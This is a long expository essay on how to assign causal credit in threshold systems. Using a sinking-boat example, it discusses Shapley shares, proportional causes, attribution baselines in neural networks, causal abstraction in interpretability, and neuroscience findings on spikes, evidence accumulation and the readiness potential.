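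We can see where these numbers come from by giving every group of passengers an interaction term. A group's term is 1 or 0, depending on whether the group sinks the boat, minus the terms of all the smaller groups inside it. In the weak boat, with all five animals back in the story, the terms are:

- 0 for each animal alone
- +1 for each minimal sufficient set: cow and donkey; cow, pig and sheep; cow, pig and mouse; donkey, pig and sheep
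- −2 for the group of cow, donkey, pig and sheep
- −1 for the group of cow, donkey, pig and mouse, and −1 for the group of cow, pig, sheep and mouse
- +1 for all five, and 0 for every other group.

The terms add up to 1, the value given to the sinking. Shapley's formula divides each term equally among the members of its group. The mouse belongs to one group of three, two groups of four and the group of five, so its share is 1/3 − 1/4 − 1/4 + 1/5 = 1/30. This equals the fraction of boarding orders in which the mouse is the pivot, 4 out of 120.

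The list supports Lewontin in one respect. Every animal has a term of 0 when it is alone, so all the credit in the weak boat comes from splitting interactions. The equal split comes from the axioms and could not be found by measuring the boat. The shares are still useful, because the two men who built the wall have to divide their pay, and a rule with stated conditions is better than an argument about volumes of mortar. But the axioms are about fair division, whereas Lewontin asked how much of an effect each cause produced.

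### A cause of the right size

If the sinking can't be divided among the passengers, perhaps we should name something other than the passengers as its cause. The philosopher Stephen Yablo holds that a cause should be neither more nor less specific than its effect requires, which he calls proportionality. *Proportionality* (2021) retells his 1992 example of a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets. Sophie pecks at a scarlet target. Yablo thinks we should name the target's redness as the cause, because she would also have pecked at any other shade of red.

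Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, makes this exact with the idea of screening off. One possible cause screens off another if, had the first occurred without the second, the effect would still have occurred. The target's redness screens off its being scarlet. Yablo also treats redness as a part of being scarlet, since to be scarlet is to be red in a more specific way. A proportional cause must pass two tests:

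1. None of its parts screens it off.
2. It screens off anything more specific of which it is a part.

For the tight boat, "the cow, the donkey, the pig, the sheep and the mouse were aboard" fails the first test because three cows would also have brought the load to 15 and sunk the boat. "The load reached 10" fails the second test because the boat floats at 10. "The load reached 15" passes both.

With all five animals aboard the weak boat, the load is also 15, but "the load reached 15" is too specific because the boat would have sunk at 9. The proportional cause is that the load reached 9. This cause passes the but-for test, since the boat would have floated if the load had not reached 9. No single animal passes the test, so overdetermination is a problem only if the cause has to be an individual animal.

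However, Yablo's principle does not rule out the mouse's boarding as a cause, because the principle compares a cause only with more and less specific versions of itself. The mouse's boarding is not a more specific version of the load's reaching 15, since the mouse could have boarded an empty boat. To rule out the mouse's boarding, we would need a much stronger principle, on which a cause must screen off every rival and no rival may screen it off.

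Yablo calls this stronger principle *superproportionality* and rejects it because it would eliminate almost every candidate. If each comparison between rivals is like a coin toss, two candidates are both eliminated 56% of the time, and five are all eliminated 98% of the time. His weaker principle can still improve our description of the last step. With 14 already aboard, it mattered only that a passenger weighing at least 1 got in, so the description doesn't need any other detail about the mouse.

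Yablo also makes the bolder claim that the scarlet colour did not cause the peck. By the same reasoning, having the five animals aboard did not cause the tight boat to sink. That is hard to believe, and naming the load requires only the milder claim that the load is the better explanation, because it leaves out details that made no difference.

### Changing the threshold

The explanation "the load reached 9" also relies on a fact about the boat, namely its threshold. Suppose the cow and the donkey cross the bay safely in the tight boat on Monday. That night, someone cuts down its sides so that it sinks at 9. On Tuesday the same two animals board and the boat sinks. The passengers don't explain the difference between the two days, because only the threshold changed.

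The neuroscientist Peter Tse thinks much of what happens in the brain is like Tuesday's sinking. Tse (2020), in *Two Types of Libertarian Free Will are Realized in the Human Brain*, calls the idea *criterial causation*. The philosopher Robert Bishop, in *Neural Basis of Free Will*, a review of Tse's 2013 book, describes it as a process in three stages:

1. Activity in the brain changes the conditions that later inputs must meet to make certain neurons fire.
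2. New inputs arrive, and their details are partly random.
3. Each receiving neuron fires if its inputs meet the conditions, and otherwise stays silent.

Tse stresses changes in the strength of the connections between neurons, which he believes can happen within milliseconds. In the formula for a threshold unit, these are changes in the weights and not in θ. The two are closely related, because dividing both sides of the formula by a positive θ gives

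(w₁/θ)x₁ + (w₂/θ)x₂ + … + (wₙ/θ)xₙ ≥ 1.

Doubling every weight therefore has the same effect as halving the threshold. Changing the weights unevenly also alters which combinations of inputs are enough to reach the threshold, so a neuron that responded to one pattern can come to respond to another.

To test whether A causes B, scientists usually change A, hold the other variables constant and see whether B changes. Tse proposes that they also hold constant the conditions that B places on its inputs. Changing those conditions can change B while A stays the same.

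Potter and Mitchell (2025), in *Beyond Mechanism*, use this idea to criticise a common way of describing experiments. With optogenetics, which switches neurons on and off with light, researchers can make a mouse feed by activating one group of cells. They often say that those cells "drive" feeding. Potter and Mitchell object that the cells have this effect only because the rest of the nervous system is set up to respond to them that way. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* gives the example of an animal that learns to approach when it hears a tone because a reward follows. If a punishment later follows instead, the animal learns to respond to the same tone with avoidance.

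Potter and Mitchell accept that there is some truth in calling criterial causation just a new name for an effect with many causes, but say that the term directs attention to how the system came to be arranged so that those causes produce that effect. This is a modest defence, since the formula already included the weights and the threshold. The better reason for attending to the weights and the threshold is that they keep changing in a neuron, while a boat's threshold usually stays the same. Someone who recorded every incoming signal but ignored these changes would often predict the wrong output.

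The philosopher Aliya Rumana, in the same discussion in The Transmitter, doubts that firing conditions are causes. They describe what a neuron would do with various inputs, while a spike is an event, and Rumana thinks it is misleading to call both causes. The boat example supports this distinction. "It sinks at 9" is true of the weak boat even when it is empty and tied to the jetty. But cutting down the sides was an event, and clearly a cause of Tuesday's sinking. It is a structuring cause in Dretske's sense. If someone cuts down the sides while the cow and the donkey are already in the boat, the same act is the triggering cause, and the boat sinks without a new passenger. So it is safest to call whatever set the threshold a cause, and to treat the threshold itself as part of the explanation of why that load was enough.

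Bishop also objects to Tse's vocabulary, because people have criteria and make assessments, whereas a neuron simply fires when its voltage passes a certain level. The objection is fair, but we can make the point about thresholds without those words. Bishop's other objections are to Tse's larger aim of showing that people have free will. Tse's argument for free will requires some physical events to be undetermined, and he thinks informational criteria have effects of their own only if some are. But lowering the sides of a boat changes whether it sinks even if every physical event is determined.

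### When the bias does most of the work

In an artificial neuron, the threshold appears as the bias, b = −θ, and a large positive bias can supply nearly all of the output. For example, a ReLU unit with a bias of 9.5 and two inputs that contribute 0.3 and 0.2 has an output of 10. Without the first input the output would be 9.7, and without either it would still be 9.5, so the bias explains why the output is so high.

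Some attribution methods cannot give that answer. They work backwards from the network's output, dividing each unit's output among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. If the method assigns no share to the bias, it divides the whole 10 between the two inputs. It gives them 6 and 4, which is 20 times what they added.

The results are worse when the inputs nearly cancel. If the second input contributes −0.29 instead of 0.2, the inputs add up to only 0.01 and the output is 9.51. Dividing that output in proportion gives the first input about 285 and the second about −276. These shares correctly add up to 9.51, but they are useless as a description of two inputs that hardly affected the output. Programmers can keep the shares from becoming so large by adding a small constant to the denominator, but the shares still attribute the bias's contribution to the inputs.

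A better solution is to treat the bias as an extra input that is always 1 and give it its own share. The shares in the first example are then 0.3, 0.2 and 9.5. Another solution is to divide only the difference that the inputs made. Integrated gradients does this if its baseline is the unit with no inputs. It leaves out the 9.5 and divides the remaining 0.5 into 0.3 and 0.2.

Giving the bias a share of the sinking doesn't work for the tight boat. Its passengers contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and its bias contributes −15. The total is 0, so shares in proportion to it are undefined. The negative bias also made sinking harder, so it would be odd to give it part of the credit. We can still say the boat sank because its bias was only −15, when a better boat would have had −20. That explanation compares two boats and doesn't give the bias a share of the sinking.

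### When the load is a valid summary

The load, which we have been calling a cause, is only a sum that we have calculated from the passengers. Researchers who study artificial networks need to know when such a summary is legitimate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that reading every weight in a network does not tell us how it works. Researchers want a simpler description in terms of a few important variables, which should be more than a convenient way to describe the network.

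*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple description of a complicated system correctly identifies its causes. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes its aim as a high-level causal explanation consistent with the system's low-level causal structure. Its central requirement is that changing a high-level variable has the same effect however we make the change at the lower level.

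For a single output without randomness, we can write this in one line. Let x be a complete list of which inputs are present, let Y(x) be the output, and let Z(x) be the proposed summary. Then Z is valid for Y if, for every pair of lists x and x′,

Z(x) = Z(x′) implies Y(x) = Y(x′).

The load of a threshold unit passes the test. The unit's output depends only on whether the sum is at least θ, so two lists with the same sum always give the same output. In the weak boat, the cow and the donkey weigh 9, as do the cow, the pig and the mouse, and both groups sink it. Three groups weigh 8 and leave it afloat: the cow and the pig; the cow, the sheep and the mouse; and the donkey, the pig and the mouse.

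The number of passengers doesn't meet the definition. If the animals always board in the usual order, the weak boat floats with one aboard and sinks with two, so an observer might conclude that two passengers sink it. But if we put only the sheep and the mouse aboard, the total is 3 and the boat floats. The definition covers every combination we could create, including those that never occur naturally, so a summary can't meet it just by matching the outcomes we happened to observe.

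Researchers test summaries of this kind in networks with an *interchange intervention*, a form of patching. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) credits Atticus Geiger and colleagues with the first use of causal abstraction to interpret AI models, and with the theory behind this method. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on one input and record the internal value that is supposed to represent Z.
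2. Start a run on a different input.
3. Replace the corresponding internal value with the recorded one, and let the run finish.
4. Check whether the output is what the simple description predicts for the new value of Z.

We could do something similar with a boat. If the load is what matters, replacing the sheep and the mouse with sandbags weighing 9 should sink the weak boat. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses the theory as a common language for many methods of interpreting networks, including patching. It also defines degrees of faithfulness, which are useful because a simple description of a large language model is unlikely to fit perfectly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes the practical goal as approximate abstraction.

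A summary that is valid for one output may not be valid for two. Suppose the weak boat has an alarm that rings when at least three passengers are aboard. The cow and the donkey sink the boat without setting off the alarm. The cow, the pig and the mouse also sink it, but the alarm rings. The load is 9 both times, so a summary that covers both the sinking and the alarm must also include the number of passengers.

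Networks are usually like the boat with the alarm, because many units read the same inputs with different weights. Each unit's load is a valid summary of the inputs for that unit, but generally not for the others. With enough units, listing the loads can be no shorter than listing the inputs. For example, if five inputs can take any values and feed five units whose weighted sums are independent of one another, the five sums determine the inputs completely.

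The load also has an advantage over the list of minimal sufficient sets. For the weak boat, "it sinks if the load is at least 9" and "it sinks if one of these four sets is aboard" always predict the same outcome, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call both behaviourally faithful. They call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* only to the extent that its intermediate steps match those inside the system. The hull settles lower with each passenger according to the weight so far, and no step depends on detecting one of the four sets, so only the explanation by load matches how the boat sinks.

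### Deciding what to change

Ross and Bassett write in *Causation in neuroscience* that causal information can identify reliable targets for preventing or changing brain disorders. By this standard, "the load reached 9" may seem unhelpful. People can reduce a boat's load only by removing something in it, and the answer doesn't identify anything to remove.

Tse quotes the philosopher Eddy Nahmias's reply to a similar charge. If many low-level states would all produce the same higher-level state, swapping one for another may change nothing. Someone who wants a different result has to change the higher-level state, and can tell from that state which low-level changes will work. If another animal weighing 3 replaces the pig, the passenger list changes but the weak boat still sinks. With the original five aboard, any change that removes more than the surplus of 6 will keep the boat afloat, and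 every minimal blocking set follows from that number.

The answer also covers changes to the boat, which a list of passengers leaves out. If a carpenter raised the sides so that the boat sank only at 16, all five animals could cross the bay together. The Shapley–Shubik shares give the cow the most credit, but they don't show that the boat would still sink if only the cow stayed ashore, or that raising the sides would keep it afloat. Lewontin wanted the full table of outcomes because it shows what would happen after a change. For the weak boat, five weights and a threshold are enough to reconstruct all 32 rows of that table.

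This reply works only for changes that affect nothing else we care about. On the boat with the alarm, removing the cow and the pig lowers the load to 7 and keeps the boat afloat, but the alarm still rings because three animals remain. Removing the cow and the donkey also leaves the alarm ringing. To keep the boat afloat and the alarm silent, at least three animals must stay ashore, which someone who knew only the load could not work out. An engineer who lowers the summed input to one unit of a network faces the same problem if other units receive the same inputs.

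## Whether order of arrival matters

The order in which passengers board a boat determines which of them is the pivot, but it doesn't change the final load. In a leaky unit, earlier inputs have had more time to fade, so the order of the inputs can change the sum and therefore whether the unit fires.

### A load that fades

Suppose a unit's load halves at each time step, an input of 4 arrives at every step, and θ is 7. The load is 4 at step 1. At step 2, half of that remains and another 4 arrives, which makes 6. At step 3 the load is 3 + 4 = 7, and the unit fires. By then the first input has halved twice and the second once, so the three inputs contribute 1, 2 and 4 to the load.

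| Missing input | Load at each step | Step at which the unit fires |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4, 6, 7 | 3 |
| first | 0, 4, 6, 7 | 4 |
| second | 4, 2, 5, 6.5, 7.25 | 5 |
| third | 4, 6, 3, 5.5, 6.75, 7.375 | 6 |

Under the but-for test, all three inputs were necessary for the unit to fire at step 3, but none was necessary for it to fire at all, because later inputs would have brought the load up to 7 anyway. If the inputs had stopped after step 3, removing any one of the three would have prevented the spike, as in the tight boat. So two units can have identical histories up to the moment they fire and still differ in whether an input was necessary for them to fire at all, depending on what inputs arrive after the spike.

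The last input matters most for timing here, since removing it delays the spike by three steps and removing the first delays it by only one. This gives the last-input view some support, but the last input has this effect because it is the most recent, and by the same reasoning the second input matters more than the first. Proportional shares reflect this, at 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The Shapley–Shubik shares for firing at step 3 are a third each, because no two of the traces add up to 7.

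If the same unit receives five inputs with the weights of the five passengers in the usual order, from 5 down to 1, the load runs 5, 6.5, 6.25, 5.125, 3.5625, and the unit never fires. If they arrive in reverse, the load runs 1, 2.5, 4.25, 6.125, 8.0625, and the unit fires at the fifth step. By then the inputs of 1, 2 and 3 have each faded to less than 1, the 4 has faded to 2, and the 5 has not faded. Those last two add up to exactly 7, and the unit would not fire if either were missing.

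Wright's test therefore counts the last two inputs as causes, but not the first three. Only the 5 is the pivot, although the 4 was just as necessary. Order matters a great deal in this example, but it separates recent inputs from old ones, and there may be more than one recent input.

### Is a later spike the same spike?

Whether a missing input would have prevented a spike or only delayed it depends on what counts as the same spike. David Lewis (1986), in the postscripts to "Causation", calls an event *fragile* to the extent that it could not have happened at a different time or in a different manner. If the spike at step 3 is fragile, removing the first input would have prevented it, and the spike at step 4 would have been a different one. If it is not fragile, removing that input would only have delayed the same spike by one step.

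Lewis thinks there is often no right answer to whether an event that happens differently is still the same event. When a singer has laryngitis, we can say that the performance should have been postponed, or that it should have been cancelled and another one scheduled, and mean the same thing. He finds the same vagueness in an imaginary neuron that fires vigorously when two inputs stimulate it together and feebly when only one does. It is hard to say whether the vigorous firing is a different event from the feeble one, and more detail about the neuron would not help.

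Lewis rejects treating all events as extremely fragile because it produces too many causes, although it would make overdetermination almost disappear. The fully loaded weak boat would presumably sink a little more slowly without the mouse, so even the mouse would be necessary for that exact sinking. But suppose eight members of a firing squad shoot a prisoner and a ninth, a gentle soldier, holds his fire. A ninth bullet would have slightly changed the death, so if the death is fragile enough, the gentle soldier caused it by not shooting. In another of Lewis's examples, Boddie eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The dinner slows the poison and slightly changes the time of death, but it does not kill him.

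In the leaky unit, an inhibitory input can have the same role as the dinner. If one takes 1 off the load at step 2, the load runs 4, 5, 6.5, 7.25, and the unit fires at step 4 instead of step 3. The inhibitory input then passes the but-for test for a spike at exactly step 4, although it only delayed the spike.

For a single unit, we could fix this by counting only inputs that make the next spike happen earlier. That rule would exclude the inhibitory input, the dinner and the soldier who held his fire. But it fails in other cases, such as when a poisoner disarms a gunman and then gives the victim a slow poison, because the poisoner both causes the death and delays it.

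Lewis suggested instead that a process should count as causal if it is just like processes elsewhere, under the same laws, in which the effect mostly depends on the cause. In the leaky unit, three inputs of 4 followed by silence make up such a process, since the spike then depends on each of them. Inputs that arrive after step 3 do not change how the first three produced the spike, so they should not stop the first three from being causes. This solution seems right, although it is unclear how to count the surroundings in which the effect "mostly" depends on the cause. It treats all three inputs alike, including the last.

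### Averaging the input before a spike

We knew the leaky unit's rule in advance, but neuroscientists have to work out a neuron's rule from its behaviour. One common method is to feed the neuron a randomly varying input, record when it fires, and average the stretches of input that came just before each spike. The result is called the *spike-triggered average*. If the input tends to be unusually high 5 milliseconds before a spike, they would naturally conclude that the neuron gives weight to inputs from 5 milliseconds ago.

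The spike-triggered average can be badly misleading about which inputs caused a spike. Suppose a unit receives an input of 1 or 0 at each step, with equal probability. It has no leak, a threshold of 2, and a reset to zero after each spike, so it fires on every second 1, and both 1s contribute equally. The input at the moment of a spike is always 1, but the input at any fixed number of steps earlier averages 1/2, the same as its overall average. The spike-triggered average therefore attributes the spike entirely to the last input. If we look back only as far as the previous spike, we always find both 1s.

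Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall (2003), in *What Causes a Neuron to Spike?*, found a similar problem in a simulated leaky integrate-and-fire unit. They had chosen the unit's rule, so they knew that the weight of an input decayed exponentially with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. The spike-triggered average was not exponential and did not settle to that rate of decay.

One reason was the reset. Input that arrived before the previous spike no longer affects the load, so each spike depends only on the input since the last one. The average therefore mixes stretches of input of many different lengths. Stronger fluctuations in the input change the typical gap between spikes, and with it the average, so the neuron can appear to have adapted even though its rule hasn't changed.

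The other reason was that a spike marks the *first* time the load crosses the threshold after a reset. The load must be rising at that moment and must have stayed below the threshold until then. Both conditions favour records in which the input surges just before the spike.

To remove the effect of earlier spikes, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall kept only isolated spikes, those that followed at least 75 milliseconds of silence. The silence itself still affected the results, because a silent neuron has not received the strong inputs that would have made it fire, so its average input is below normal. They therefore examined both the average and the variation of the input before isolated spikes, and separated the patterns that ran through the whole silence from those confined to the moments before the spike.

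Two patterns were confined in this way. The first was the exponential decay they had been looking for. The second came from the first-crossing condition and was concentrated in about the last 5 milliseconds. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall argue that the second pattern necessarily accompanies a spike but should not be considered part of the cause.

A surge of input just before a spike is poor evidence that the last input was especially important, because much of the surge comes from choosing records that end in a crossing. In the exponential pattern, recent inputs have more weight, as they should in a leaky unit, but every input since the reset has some. The method recovers the rule for computing the load, which fits the view that the load is the cause better than the view that the pivot is.

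### Evidence that arrives after the decision

Similar distortions appear in research on how people and animals make simple judgements. In a widely used model, the brain adds up evidence for each option until the total reaches a limit, called a *bound*, and then commits to a choice.

Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008), in *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions*, trained two monkeys to judge which way a cloud of flickering dots was moving. The dots appeared for 80 to 1,500 milliseconds, and the monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. For about the first 420 milliseconds, their accuracy improved with viewing time about as fast as it would if they were adding up the evidence perfectly, but after that it improved much less.

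Many researchers had attributed this kind of shortfall to a leak. If early evidence fades, a longer look adds little, and the latest evidence should influence the choice most. A bound would also limit the benefit of a longer look, but the earliest evidence should then have the most influence, because the monkey would ignore any evidence that arrived after the total reached the bound.

To find out which was right, Kiani and colleagues examined long trials in which the dots had no overall direction. The dots still drifted slightly one way or the other by chance, and early drifts were more strongly related to the monkeys' choices than late ones. In a second experiment, with one monkey, a 200-millisecond pulse made the motion slightly stronger or weaker at a random time. In trials of 700 milliseconds or more, early pulses shifted the monkey's choices, but pulses in the later half had no detectable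 effect. Both results support a bound.

The last input before a response may not be the one that took the total over the bound. In a long trial, the total may cross the bound well before the dots disappear, and evidence that arrives after the crossing plays no part in the decision.

A simple random walk shows how a bound can make equally weighted evidence look unequal. Suppose each piece of evidence moves a total up or down by 1 with equal probability, and the decision comes when the total reaches +2 or −2. The table shows how often a piece of evidence points the same way as the final choice. The first three rows count pieces of evidence from the start of a trial that lasts long enough for a decision, and they include evidence that arrives after the decision. The last two rows count back from the decision.

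| Piece of evidence | Agrees with the choice |
|---|---|
| first or second | 75% |
| third or fourth | 62.5% |
| fifth or sixth | 56.25% |
| last two before the decision | 100% |
| anything before those two | 50% |

Every piece of evidence moved the total by the same amount until the decision. Early evidence appears to matter most when we count from the start, because later evidence often arrives after the decision. If we count back from the decision instead, only the last two pieces appear to matter, because the walk can only reach a bound from zero by taking two steps in the same direction.

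In *Psychophysical reverse correlation reflects both sensory and decision-making processes*, Okazawa, Sha and colleagues (2018) proved a version of this for a standard model of decisions. If the bound is constant and people respond the instant they reach it, averaging the evidence from the start of each trial recovers the true weights, so the bound alone does not distort the estimate. Distortion arises when the average includes evidence that came after the decision, either because researchers set the viewing time or because the response takes a variable time to carry out.

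They then tested people on two tasks, judging the direction of moving dots and deciding which of two faces a changing picture resembled more. The influence of the evidence fell over time when they averaged trials from the start, but rose to a peak and then dropped when they averaged back from the response. A model with constant weights reproduced both patterns, and allowing the weights to change over time did not significantly improve the fit.

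A peak shortly before a response is therefore weak evidence about what triggered the response. Maruyama, Sato and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse-Correlation Analysis of Real-Time Perceptual Decision for Dynamic Visual Stimuli*, found a sharp peak 300 to 400 milliseconds before people pressed a button, and took it to show what mainly triggers such decisions. The model used by Okazawa and colleagues would produce such a peak even if evidence from every moment had equal weight.

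Later evidence sometimes counts for more. Tohidi-Moghaddam, Zabbah and colleagues (2018), in *Sequence-dependent sensitivity explains the accuracy of decisions when cues are separated*, showed four people two 120-millisecond pulses of moving dots, separated by up to about a second. People were more accurate when the stronger pulse came second. A leak is an unlikely explanation, because the length of the gap made no difference to their accuracy. In the best-fitting model, people extracted information from the second pulse at a different rate. The study is small, but it repeats an earlier finding. A later input can therefore have a larger weight for reasons unrelated to its being the pivot.

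All these results assume that the brain adds up evidence. If a single strong moment could trigger a choice by itself, the case for crediting the last input would be much stronger. In *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions*, Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues (2023) use data from humans, rats and monkeys to defend the view that evidence accumulates over time.

Outside the laboratory, the support is more mixed. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that applied such models to driving and other behaviour in traffic. Several comparisons favoured accumulation models over models that apply a threshold to the evidence at a single moment, but accumulation models did not consistently outperform every other kind of model. The review also notes that a model with only one bound, such as one for braking, predicts when an action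 happens, not which action it is. Likewise, the pivot mainly explains the timing of an outcome.

### The build-up before a voluntary movement

Lining up records at a crossing has also affected a debate about free will. In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered the *readiness potential*, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that can begin a second or more before a voluntary movement. Benjamin Libet later asked people to move whenever they liked and to report when they first felt the urge. The readiness potential began well before the reported urge, and many people concluded that the brain starts to prepare a movement before the person is aware of deciding to make it.

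Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the build-up may reflect random fluctuations rather than preparation. In their model, being told to move at some point gives a leaky unit a weak, steady input that holds its load a little below the threshold, and random fluctuations eventually take it over. Researchers see the readiness potential only after lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging them. In the model, this aligns the random fluctuations at the point where the load crossed the threshold.

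The average load before a crossing slopes upwards even when the inputs are random, because a load that is high now was probably fairly high a moment ago. Suppose a load halves at each step and receives only random inputs that follow a bell curve centred on zero. Across all the moments when the load is 8, its average was 4 one step earlier, 2 two steps earlier and 1 three steps earlier. These averages form a smooth ramp, although nothing began to push the load upwards three steps ago. Selecting only first crossings changes the ramp's shape but doesn't remove it.

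Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings by fitting how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model closely matched the shape of the readiness potential up to 150 milliseconds before the movement. This match is better evidence for the model than a direct fit to the potential would be, because they had not used the potential's shape to choose the settings.

They also tested a new prediction, that if the load fluctuates all the time, it will sometimes be near the threshold when something interrupts the person. They played clicks at unpredictable moments and asked people to move as soon as they heard one. Before the fastest responses, the brain signal began shifting in the direction of the readiness potential before the click, so the shift could not have been preparation for it.

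Later work has supported parts of this account and complicated others. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (2018), Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues compared movements people chose to make with movements made on instruction. Before the chosen movements, brain signals became more similar across trials, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. The random model could reproduce this only by also assuming that the noise in its input decreased before the movement. Schurger's *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (2018) revised the model to use noise that is correlated over time, as noise in the brain is.

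In a rival model, *linear ballistic accumulation*, the load climbs without moment-to-moment noise, in a straight line whose slope varies from trial to trial. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023) examines what the evidence for random fluctuations establishes. The straight-line model can also account for the waiting times and the shape of the potential, so we can't use those two results to choose between the models.

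Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025, *Probing for intentions*) tested whether the build-up reflects a conscious intention. People pressed a key whenever they liked after about three seconds, but in some trials a tone told them to stop. They then reported whether they had been preparing to move. Earlier studies had found a build-up before the tone when people said yes. The researchers excluded trials in which people pressed the key within 200 milliseconds of the tone, because it was too late to stop, and the difference between "yes" and "no" trials disappeared. It returned when they counted the excluded trials as "yes" trials.

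They conclude that the early build-up does not mark the start of a conscious intention. The analysis had only 20 participants, so it could have missed a small difference. *The performance of mind*, a 2026 review, still interprets the build-up as a gradual recruitment of neurons towards a threshold, following a conscious decision that people made when they agreed to do the task.

If the random model is right, the fluctuation that crosses the threshold is a good example of a pivot. It explains why a person moved at that moment rather than two seconds later, but not why they moved at all. The steady input was holding the load near the threshold, so another fluctuation would soon have crossed it. If the load climbs in a straight line instead, the last addition is no different from those before it.

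### The causal set of a spike

So far, each input has had its full effect as soon as it arrived. In a more realistic unit, an input's effect builds up after it arrives, so the load can cross the threshold when nothing is arriving, in which case the crossing has no pivot.

Dold and Petersen (2025), in *Causal pieces*, study networks of units like this. An input of weight w that arrives at time s adds

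w × (1 − e^(−(t − s)/τ))

to the load at any later time t, where τ sets how quickly its effect builds up. These units have no leak, and each fires at most once. Suppose θ is 7 and we measure time in units of τ. An input of weight 5 arrives at time 0, and one of weight 4 at time 1. The load is only 3.2 when the second input arrives. It reaches 7 at about time 2.07, with both effects still growing.

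Dold and Petersen define the *causal set* of a spike as all the inputs that arrived before it, which in the example means both inputs. The set need not be minimal, unlike the sets of pixels that Kar and colleagues computed for binary spiking networks, and it can include inhibitory inputs. The definition makes sense for explaining the exact time of the spike, because every earlier input made the spike come sooner or later. It amounts to the but-for test for a very fragile event, so it has the drawback that Lewis pointed out. An inhibitory input that held the unit back belongs to the causal set of the spike, just as the dinner would belong to the causes of Boddie's death.

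Small changes in timing usually cause small changes in the output. For instance, if the input of weight 4 arrives slightly later, the unit fires slightly later. But when a change in timing alters which inputs are in the causal set, the spike can jump to a different time or vanish. An inhibitory input of weight −3, added to the example, makes no difference if it arrives at time 2.1, because the unit has already fired. If it arrives at time 2.0, when the load is about 6.85, the load immediately begins to fall and never reaches 7, because the three weights add up to only 6.

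Order therefore matters in this kind of unit mainly because it determines which inputs arrive before the spike. The last of these inputs has no special role in the definition.

Dold and Petersen used the causal set, an idea from earlier work, to measure what a network can compute. A *causal piece* is their term for a region of inputs and weights in which the same connections cause the output. They proved that a network with few pieces cannot approximate certain functions closely. They also trained 200 small networks on a classification task and found that those with more pieces before training tended to be more accurate afterwards. These results show that causal sets are useful for describing how a network's inputs determine its output, though not that a causal set is the right answer to what caused a spike.

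### Learning from near misses

Inputs that barely reach or barely miss the threshold may also help a neuron learn. To improve an animal's behaviour, a neuron needs some way to detect whether its own spikes lead to more reward. Comparing the reward when it fires with the reward when it doesn't can be misleading, because neighbouring neurons receive similar inputs and tend to fire at the same time.

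Suppose the reward is 10 when a neighbour fires and 0 when it doesn't, and our neuron has no effect on the reward. The neighbour fires 90% of the time when our neuron fires and 10% of the time when our neuron is silent. The average reward is then 9 when our neuron fires and 1 when it is silent, so our neuron's firing appears to add 8 to the reward.

Some computational neuroscientists have proposed that neurons avoid this error by comparing only periods when their summed input peaked close to θ. The neuron records the highest level its input reached in each short period. It then takes the average reward when that level was just above θ and subtracts the average reward when it was just below. The rest of the network is in almost the same state in both cases, so any difference in reward must come from the spike. In the invented example, the neighbour might fire about half the time in both cases.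 The average reward would then be 5 in each, and the estimated effect would correctly be zero.

Economists call the same method *regression discontinuity* and use it, for example, to compare students who just passed the mark for a scholarship with students who just missed it. The method assumes that everything else changes smoothly around the threshold. So far, the evidence that neurons could learn this way comes from simulations of simple networks, which don't establish that real neurons do.

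The proposal does not support the last-input view, even though one small input can decide whether the neuron fires in a close call. The method measures what a spike does to the reward, not what caused the spike, so it gives no reason to credit one input over another. It also works only because the deciding input is as good as random. If the inputs that just triggered a spike differed in some important way from those that just failed to, the two groups would not be comparable. A neuron whose load is always far from its threshold could not use the method, because it would have no close calls to compare.

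## What the outcome is compared with

A neuron that learns from close calls compares the times it barely fired with the times it nearly did. Every method of assigning credit for an outcome relies on some comparison, though people often leave it unstated. The but-for test and the argument for the pivot each specify the comparison in advance, but with integrated gradients we have to choose a baseline. So far we have used an empty boat as that baseline.

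A different baseline gives different shares. Suppose the boat is the cow's and the cow is always in it, so that we want to know why the boat sank today and not on other days. The baseline is then a boat with only the cow aboard, at a load of 5. If L′ is the baseline load and xᵢ′ is the baseline value of input i, the attribution of input i becomes

[ wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′) / (L − L′) ] × [ g(L) − g(L′) ].

The cow is aboard in both cases, so its x − x′ is zero and it gets no share. The other four added 10 to the load, so the donkey gets 4/10, the pig 3/10, the sheep 2/10 and the mouse 1/10. These shares are the same for the tight boat and the weak one, because both boats float at a load of 5.

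Even if we average over boarding orders, we still have to choose which animals start aboard. If the cow always does, the weak boat sinks as soon as the others add a total of 4. The donkey is then the pivot in 14 of the 24 possible orders, the pig in 6, and the sheep and the mouse in 2 each. The donkey's share rises from 28% to 58%, and the sheep no longer ranks above the mouse.

The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog recommends a neutral baseline, one for which the network's output is nearly zero, such as a black image. This was meant to let people read the attributions as facts about the input alone, but the attributions also depend on which neutral baseline is chosen. For the weak boat, 19 of the 32 possible combinations of passengers leave it afloat, so all 19 are neutral. Each gives a different set of shares, because an animal gets nothing if it is already in the baseline. Similarly,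 when the baseline is a black image, any black pixel in the picture gets an attribution of zero, even if the network recognised a cat by its black fur.

### Why nothing happened

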